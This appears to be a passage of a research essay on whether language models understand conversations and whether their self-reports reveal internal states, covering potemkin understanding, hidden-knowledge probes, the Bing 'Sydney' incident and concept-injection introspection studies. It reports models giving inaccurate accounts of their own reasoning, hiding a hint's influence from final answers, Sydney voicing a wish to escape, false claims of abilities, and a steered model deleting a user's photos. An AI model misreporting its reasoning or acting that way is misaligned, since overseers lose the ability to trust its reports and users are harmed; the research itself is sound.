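The hypothesis is about a person who writes as well as the model, but no such person took part. The human score for writing came from the datasets' reference answers, some of which showed little attempt at good writing. For a question about why Austin had a drink at a bar after a rough day at work, the reference answer was "Settle down", while the model wrote two sentences about stress and relaxation.

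The human score for choosing came from other people. The team selected these workers for careful work and took the majority vote of three. If each worker were right 85% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right 94% of the time. Averaging the workers' individual scores would have given a fairer comparison with a single model.

Another difference is that a written line passes if it is any of the many acceptable ways to continue the conversation, whereas only one option on the list counts as right.

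A further problem with the subtle summaries is that GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, in response to source text in which the researchers had swapped up to two names or similar details. Guessing among four or fewer options would score at least 25%, so GPT-4's score of 19% suggests that something drew it towards the wrong summaries, possibly their resemblance to its own style. GPT-4 still failed to check the details, but it could do that and still have some idea of what the article says.

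For the interrogative test, West and colleagues assumed that people would answer almost perfectly about their own writing, but people might well have got some of GPT-4's questions wrong. In one of GPT-4's stories, three friends build a house. Two put up the framework, walls and roof, and the third "managed the plumbing and electrical fittings". GPT-4 answered that the story suggested the plumbing came after the walls. The researchers counted this as an error because builders usually install pipes first, but it is a reasonable reading of the story. GPT-4 made a less excusable error when it answered that one of the friends, Bob, had sketched the house once, because in the story the friends spent years saving money and sketching designs.

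Comparing a model with itself avoids the problem of the human baseline. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then, acting as a grader, marked the same answer wrong.

### Why a few exam questions are enough for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a good exam result might be weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. People misunderstand things in few and predictable ways, so a short exam can test their understanding. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

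An interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 to each possible example that counts as valid and 0 to each that doesn't. One interpretation, f*, is correct. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of them must be f*.

Suppose people only ever had three ideas of what a haiku is: a 5-7-5 poem, a 5-8-5 poem, or any three-line poem. One question would then make a keystone set. If the examiner shows a 5-8-5 poem, people with either wrong idea would accept it, so anyone who rejects it has the right idea. But if every pattern of answers were possible, people could sort just 20 poems into haikus and other poems in 2^20, or about a million, ways. The examiner would have to ask about all 20 to be sure that somebody sorts them all correctly.

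A language model may not share people's small set of misunderstandings, so it could answer a keystone set correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages said to be only façades. Melanie Mitchell, whose 2022 article with Krakauer reported the survey on understanding, has a similar worry. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is a form of "alien intelligence" and that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it.

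The theory assumes too much about people. In the LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic objects that students memorise definitions and pass exams without deep understanding. Keystone sets therefore exist only approximately for people. A weaker version of the argument still holds, which is that the same exam result is stronger evidence of understanding when the test-taker has fewer ways to answer correctly without understanding.

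### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues took definitions as their keystones. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. A model that had defined a concept correctly then had to use it in three ways:

1. Classifying: deciding whether something is an example of the concept, such as whether two words form a near rhyme.
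2. Generating: writing an example that meets extra conditions, such as being about friendship and containing the word "gravity".
3. Editing: changing an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, such as completing a haiku that has a gap.

The published failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for generating and editing. The models got 27.5% of the classification answers wrong, and the team doubled that rate so that 1 would equal chance, since guessing yes or no produces 50% errors. The LessWrong post halves all three rates, but the team doubled only the classification rate, so the raw rate for generating and editing is 40%.

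The table shows raw error rates. The last column comes from a separate test, in which each model wrote examples and non-examples of the concepts and then, in a new conversation, classified each one as an example or a non-example.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing | Contradicting its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
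| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then wrote lines that did not rhyme and, when asked whether they rhymed, said that they did not. It is hard to think of a human misunderstanding that would lead to all three answers.

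Many of the other failures are more ambiguous. Some of the game-theory prompts required every number in a table of payoffs to be different, so a model could understand the concept and still fail on the arithmetic. Gemini 2.0 failed every generating task in game theory but only 18% of those in psychology. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 editing answers, so the 40% for editing mostly reflects game theory. In psychology, the models classified biases in 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Psychologists decided by majority vote whether each post showed a given bias, and people could reasonably disagree with them.

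No people took the same tests. People who can explain a rhyme scheme can probably use one, but I doubt that everyone who can define a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium can construct one with given probabilities.

The scores in the last column don't depend on a comparison with humans, and they vary far more between models than the scores in the other columns. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer, contradicted their own examples 2% and 1.5% of the time, against 32% for GPT-4o. Reasoning seems to remove most of these contradictions. But a model can apply the same wrong idea consistently, and DeepSeek-R1 was no better than DeepSeek-V3 at generating and was worse at editing.

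Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write new questions about a concept, answer them and grade the answers. The graders were wrong or disagreed with the answers about 31% of the time, and o3-mini did no better than average. But the researchers told the grader to accept an answer only if its reasoning was completely correct, so a stricter grader could look less coherent. Ordinary slips would also count as misunderstandings.

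### Do newer models still have the gap?

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the same idea to five models from 2026. It used ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of 400 public puzzles.

The models then had to use each puzzle's rule in five other tasks: write a program for it, judge five pairs of grids, make a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. Gemini passed all five tasks on 58% of the puzzles, GPT-5.4 on 47% and Claude on 38%. On 50 new puzzles the researchers designed, no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time.

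Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a model that passed each task 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 0.85^5 = 44% of the time. To see how much the variety of tasks mattered, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had already passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tasks, compared with 20.2% of trials with five attempts at a single kind of task. Most of these failures therefore look like general unreliability, and only a small part comes from being able to use a rule in one way but not another.

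The team also looked at cases where a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another task. The answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected, since a program that follows the right rule has to disagree with a wrong answer, but it does show that the models were seldom following a slightly different rule of their own. They had worked out the right rule in one conversation and failed to apply it in another, usually when they were allowed little reasoning.

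*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) found similar unreliability in November. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of ten versions of a puzzle in 93% of cases, but all ten in only 23%. A solver that got each version right about 86% of the time would also get all ten right in 23% of cases, so a model that misses some versions may still grasp the rule fairly well.

Unreliability cannot explain every result. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared how models answered riddles that depend on a trick and questions that contain none. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.8% of the riddles correctly but only 30.1% of the questions without a trick, because it often looked for one anyway. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse on the riddles (81.3%) but better on the other questions (61.6%). Most of the models made the same mistake as Opus, though Gemini 3.1 Pro largely avoided it. The form of the question seems to have influenced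 these answers more than its content did.

Models also still have difficulty checking their own work. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested models on working out and applying the laws of invented worlds, including one where force equals mass times velocity. The models often missed their errors when they reviewed their work.

The gap has narrowed for the simplest contradictions, such as writing a near rhyme and then denying that it is one. It is harder to tell whether the gap has narrowed for flexible use of a concept, because the newer tests are more difficult and use grids and riddles instead of the original 32 concepts.

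### When recognising is easier than writing

The paradox reverses when a task has only one right answer or very strict rules. West and colleagues found this exception themselves when they asked GPT-4 for texts such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the last. On tasks like this, GPT-4 was often better at checking whether its text obeyed the rules than at writing one that did.

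Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found the same order for facts. They trained eight open models on sentences stating invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure before they could name it. When asked about share prices and basketball scores from events with moderate coverage on the web, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 could likewise recognise the right figure but not supply it.

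This fits the results on dialogue. A conversation can continue in many good ways, so a model can write a good line without being able to tell good lines from subtly bad ones. But the invented disease has only one cure, so a model must have learned the cure's name to write it, though it needs less to say yes when someone suggests the name.

Davidson and colleagues changed a fact about a cure and trained the models on the new version. When asked for the cure, the models named the new one, but when asked whether each cure was correct, they accepted both the old and the new.

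### Answers that a model never writes

Some right answers appear neither in what a model writes nor in what it confirms. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, looked for them with probes. If a model answers that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford, the probe uses the model's internal state at "Hartford" to predict whether the answer is right. Given one right and one wrong answer by Mistral 7B to trivia questions, the probe ranked the right one higher 85% of the time, compared with 75% for the best measure based on the model's output probabilities.

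The team then had the model generate 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This barely helped on questions that the model usually got right. But accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of error, including cases where the model usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*. They pair every right answer to a question with every wrong one. A model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. External scores use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, while internal scores can also use its internal states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external one.

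One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows three ways of scoring Gemma 2 9B's answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is right | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
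| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them orders three pairs correctly, so K, the share of pairs ordered correctly, is 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer is right gives a K of 5/8, and the probe gives 8/8. Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

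Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

Some of this counts as "knowledge" only loosely. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first but gave it a probability of only 0.465, which means the answer was estimated to be more likely wrong than right. The probe had also trained on about 2,000 other questions of the same four kinds, about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, so it may have partly learned what right answers to such questions look like. Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one task seldom beat the output probabilities on a different task, which suggests that a model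 has no single internal signal for truth. However, Gekhman and colleagues' measure compares answers to the same question, so a probe could not score well just by detecting which questions were hard.

The practical gain was small. Letting the probe choose among 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the right answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have reached 32.0%.

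Neither team ran an intervention, so their results don't show whether the models use this information. If the models don't use it, it would not count as understanding in the sense adopted here. The facts also come from training, not from a user. The probes that recovered who lived where, even when the model answered wrongly, are closer to the case of a chatbot that has followed a conversation but replies badly.

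A chatbot's text can therefore make its understanding look better or worse than it is, and the two errors need different remedies. More varied questions can expose a model that defines a haiku correctly but cannot recognise one, but they help much less when a model keeps answering "BMW". A yes-or-no question helps a little, but Gemma rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" as equally likely to be right, and only its internal states distinguished the two answers.

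## Do a chatbot's statements about itself reveal its internal states?

Probing Gemma required access to the model's weights. Most users can only ask a chatbot about itself, and it will readily describe what it wants, how it feels and how it reached an answer. Researchers call these statements self-reports. "I understand" is a self-report, so if self-reports were reliable, a user could find out whether a chatbot understands a conversation by asking it.

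### The chatbot that called itself Sydney

On Valentine's Day 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot for about two hours. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that the transcript ran to about 10,000 words. The chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney, which Fortune (2023) identified as the developers' code name for the project. It also wrote that it wanted to escape from the search engine and was in love with Roose. According to a later Fortune article, it wrote that Roose was "not happily married".

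Statements like these had already persuaded at least one expert, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, whom the company fired in 2022 after he claimed that its language model LaMDA was sentient. Friendly Letter's *A Columnist Meets An AI Chatbot Stalker* reprints a passage in which Roose recalls rolling his eyes at Lemoine's credulity. Roose knew fairly well how chatbots worked, but he had trouble sleeping after talking to Sydney. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) withdrew the praise he had given the new Bing a week earlier.

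On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) linked the change to such incidents. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model" and told users to clear the conversation after each session by clicking a broom icon. Microsoft soon raised the limits to 6 and 60, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

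Clicking the broom icon in Bing's chat would have ended Sydney's infatuation by clearing the transcript. But the network could still have had an internal state for the infatuation while it was processing that text. Clearing a conversation about who has an umbrella would also remove every trace of that information, even if the network had represented it internally.

### A character in a text

Schmidt, who compared chatbots to chess engines that would play either side, proposed in the same week that the language model is the author of a character. On this view, Sydney is a fictional character like Hamlet, whose lines the network adds to the transcript. Each new line has to fit the earlier ones. Once Sydney has confessed a secret love, Schmidt argues, the character has to keep returning to the subject, because hardly anyone would make such a confession and then happily drop it.

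Shanahan developed a similar account with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds in a 2023 article on role play. Under this account, people can say that the character wants or believes something without attributing wants or beliefs to the network. In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, McGregor (2023) compared Roose's conversation to improvised theatre, in which performers build on what their partners offer.

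Role play also explains some false claims about abilities. Schmidt describes a user who gave Bing's chatbot the same coded message several times. The chatbot produced a different translation each time and sometimes claimed to have used a website to decode the message. Schmidt argues that this happens because training rewards the model for writing a character more capable than the system itself. The same explanation could apply to ChatGPT's claim to have read Amanda Guinzburg's essays.

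The account is hard to refute, because almost any statement would fit some character. It also doesn't explain what happens inside the network. An author who writes a consistent Hamlet has to keep track of what Hamlet knows and wants. A chatbot could return to the subject of love by a simple rule, much as ELIZA returned to the boyfriend, but working Roose's marriage into the courtship takes more than repetition. The experiments on open models and on Claude found internal states that differ between playing a character and writing about one, and states that represent the current speaker's emotion. Bing's network may well have had similar states for Sydney. If so, "I love you" would have been a fairly accurate report about the character, but it would not have been evidence that the network loved anyone.

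### How Claude adds and how it explains adding

A model can also be wrong about how it did something as simple as a sum. Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One pathway estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. A total in the nineties that ends in 5 must be 95. But when asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

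Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding. Its explanation describes a correct way to add, but not the one it used.

Claude sometimes described its own computation more accurately when it wrote out its reasoning. When it needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote a calculation that used the square root of 64, and its internal states represented that step. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no evidence of. Their method captures only part of what the network computes, so they could have missed it. But when they gave Claude a hint about the answer, they could see it working backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer.

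A self-report can also depend on the wrong internal state. By default, Claude says that it doesn't have enough information to answer, but an internal state for familiar names switches this default off. Claude therefore answered questions about Michael Jordan but not about an invented Michael Batkin. When researchers activated the state for familiar names, Claude claimed that Batkin played chess. Claude's "I don't know" depended on whether the name was familiar, not on whether Claude knew anything about the person. This could explain why chatbots sometimes invent facts about people whose names they have merely seen.

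### What written reasoning leaves out

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might show how they reached the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this with 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

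The models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also depended on which hint was given.

| What the hint claimed | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
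| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

These figures depend heavily on the judge. A keyword search, backed up by three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6% for the same cases. Some models may also have switched for reasons unrelated to the hint, since any added sentence can change a close decision.

Users who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, hints came up in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models recognise the influence of hints and systematically suppress it. This claim is too strong, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, which they could do without explaining their choice.

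*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Leaving out a cause is different from giving a false one, but someone who wants to know why a chatbot chose an answer would want the reasoning to mention the professor.

### Planting a concept

It is usually hard to check a self-report because nobody knows what the correct report would be. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by choosing the internal state first. The main experiment worked as follows:

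1. Record Claude's internal state after a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average state for other words. What remains is a pattern for bread.
2. Tell Claude that researchers can plant "thoughts" in its network, and that they will do so in some trials but not in others.
3. Ask whether it detects one and what it is about, while adding the pattern to its internal states.
4. Count a success only if Claude reports a planted thought before mentioning the concept, and then names the concept correctly.

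It matters whether a model reports a planted concept before or after the concept shows up in its text, because the model can also notice it by reading its own words. In one trial, Claude denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, and only then changed its answer.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept. Planting concepts also didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so it wasn't just becoming more agreeable.

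Suppose researchers plant a concept in half of all trials, and Claude detects it 20% of the time. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. A report of a planted concept would then raise the probability that there is one from 50% to at least 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03) = 87%. The absence of a report would lower it only to 0.80 / (0.80 + 1) = 44%. So Claude's reports are fairly good evidence of a planted concept here, but we can infer almost nothing from the lack of a report.

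Researchers can't check most of what Claude added to its reports. When the planted concept was "constellations", it described Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly, and Lindsey warns that such details may be invented. Claude's reports were also much less informative when the researchers didn't tell it about planted thoughts. When they just asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes 20% of the time with nothing planted and 42% of the time with a concept planted. Only 2 of 50 answers with a concept planted suggested that it had noticed the concept.

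In another experiment, on intentions, the researchers inserted the word "bread" into Claude's response where it made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude called it an accident. But if they also added the pattern for bread to its internal states before that word, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. The answer therefore depended partly on an earlier internal state, not only on whether the word fitted the conversation.

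### What do the models notice?

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. Among trials with intelligible replies, Qwen3-235B reported a planted thought 53.9% of the time at its best layer, and Llama 3.1 405B did so 31.7% of the time. Qwen had no false alarms in 30 control trials, and Llama had none in 50. But the models correctly named the concept in at most 14% of trials at any layer, and "apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses. The models seem to detect an anomaly and then guess the concept.

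Planted concepts also led Qwen to make absurd claims. At one setting, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported planted thoughts more often than that at the same setting, so a tendency to say yes doesn't explain all of its correct reports.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models could tell a planted thought from an odd prompt. In some trials they left the internal states alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported a planted thought anyway. When they added "the prompt was manipulated" as an option, Llama did little better than chance. They conclude that the models may be detecting anything unusual, including unusual text. They couldn't run the test on Claude.

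They also argue that real introspection requires the network to represent its own representations, and that correct reports can't establish that it does. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold. This objection matters less if the question is only whether a report is evidence of an internal state. A smoke alarm has no concept of smoke, but it is still useful evidence of smoke unless toast sets it off too. The odd prompts are a more serious problem because they produce the same reports when the internal state is absent.

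Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, disturbed its internal states at one of them and asked it which one. The fully pretrained model was right 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. But a linear probe could identify the sentence 98.3% of the time early in training, when the model's own answers were still no better than chance, and 37.2% of the time before any training. The disturbance is so easy to detect that a model could learn to report it without being able to report much else about itself, such as how it does addition.

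### States that go unreported

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced part of the mechanism by which the open model Gemma 3 27B detects a "thought" planted in its internal activity. One group of internal features promotes the answer "No" by default, and features that respond to the planted pattern suppress that group. The version of Gemma that had only been pretrained lacked this mechanism, and its answers reported a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been planted.

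Fine-tuning may also teach models to deny states that they could report. When the researchers removed the internal pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8% of trials, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion weights detected planted concepts 0.3% of the time, but 39.9% of the time after it had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

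Role play alone doesn't seem to explain that increase, because false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. If the document had merely turned a chatbot that denies having thoughts into one that claims to have them, false alarms should have risen about as much as hits. The role seems to affect whether the model reports a state, but the state still seems to affect the content of the report. Gemma did make up detections when the researchers asked it to write a scene in which an AI describes its internal state.

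Some states went unreported no matter how the question was worded. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) used a pattern that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. When Ferrara added this pattern to Qwen2.5-32B, the model chose to delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% when Ferrara added a pattern for sadness. Yet in 2,880 trials with added patterns, the model never named pain when the pain pattern was the one added.

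Probes could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly at the point where the models wrote their reports. Two smaller models also learned to name the state correctly after a little extra training, so the information was available to them.

"Pain" may be the wrong name for this state. When Ferrara had a model complete "I feel:", the pattern produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but none about physical pain, so a model that doesn't call the state pain isn't necessarily wrong. But every answer Qwen2.5-32B gave without extra training also stated that nothing had changed, which was false whatever the state is called.

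### One cause for the choice and the report

Planted concepts are artificial, whereas in ordinary use people want to know whether a chatbot's account of a decision reflects what produced it. Van Duijn and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether models can describe themselves more accurately than an outsider could. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than did a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

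Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the cause of the report inside the network. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes, and the model learned to pick the option with the higher total:

total = sum over attributes of weight × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

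Suppose Gregor Samsa is choosing between two washing machines that differ only in noise, which has a weight of −100, and price, which has a weight of −50. The first is 20% of the way up the noise range and 80% of the way up the price range, so it scores −20 − 40 = −60. The second is at 70% for noise and 20% for price, so it scores −70 − 10 = −80. Samsa should therefore buy the first machine, which is quieter.

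The model was never told these weights during training. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how much each attribute counted and compared its answers with the weights implied by its choices. Early in training, its choices already correlated with the hidden weights at 0.82, but its self-reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences.

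The researchers then built 32 pairs of models that chose about equally well, but only one model in each pair reported on itself accurately. They measured which added weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of importance and 0 means unrelated patterns, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. Both tasks relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, while in the inaccurate ones reporting still relied most on layer 38 but choosing relied most on layer 49. The information at the later layer seems to have been in the wrong place for the part of the network that produces reports.

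Interventions supported this. When the researchers kept only the weights that mattered most for one task, the accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer of those weights to recover the same share of their behaviour on the other task.

The two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's self-reports are wrong. An accurate model with a low score might be right for unrelated reasons, like a person who guesses their own motives correctly. The preferences were also much simpler than anything Sydney claimed to have.

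### When a self-report is evidence

A self-report is good evidence of an internal state when an independent check on that state confirms it. In Lindsey's experiment, the researchers could check the report because they had planted the concept themselves. When Claude described how it did addition, the check contradicted its description. Nobody has published a check on Sydney's claim to love Roose. Such a check would have to distinguish a state that represents a character in love from the state of a network that is itself in love, and nobody knows how to recognise the latter.

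Asking the chatbot again doesn't independently check its first answer, because the same training and role shape both answers. A probe trained only on what the model says about itself has the same weakness, since it may learn to predict those statements rather than the model's internal states. If a model repeatedly reports planted concepts correctly, researchers can place some trust in its later reports of that kind without checking each one, but not in its remarks about how the concept felt.

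Suppose a user planning the trip to the Golden Gate Bridge turns down Tuesday, and the chatbot replies, "I understand, Tuesday doesn't work." Researchers could check this statement with the test for common ground, in which they change the state that records the refusal. If the chatbot then started planning for Tuesday but still said it understood, the statement would not depend on the state that guides its planning. A user who can't run this test learns more from whether the next plan is for Wednesday than from the statement.
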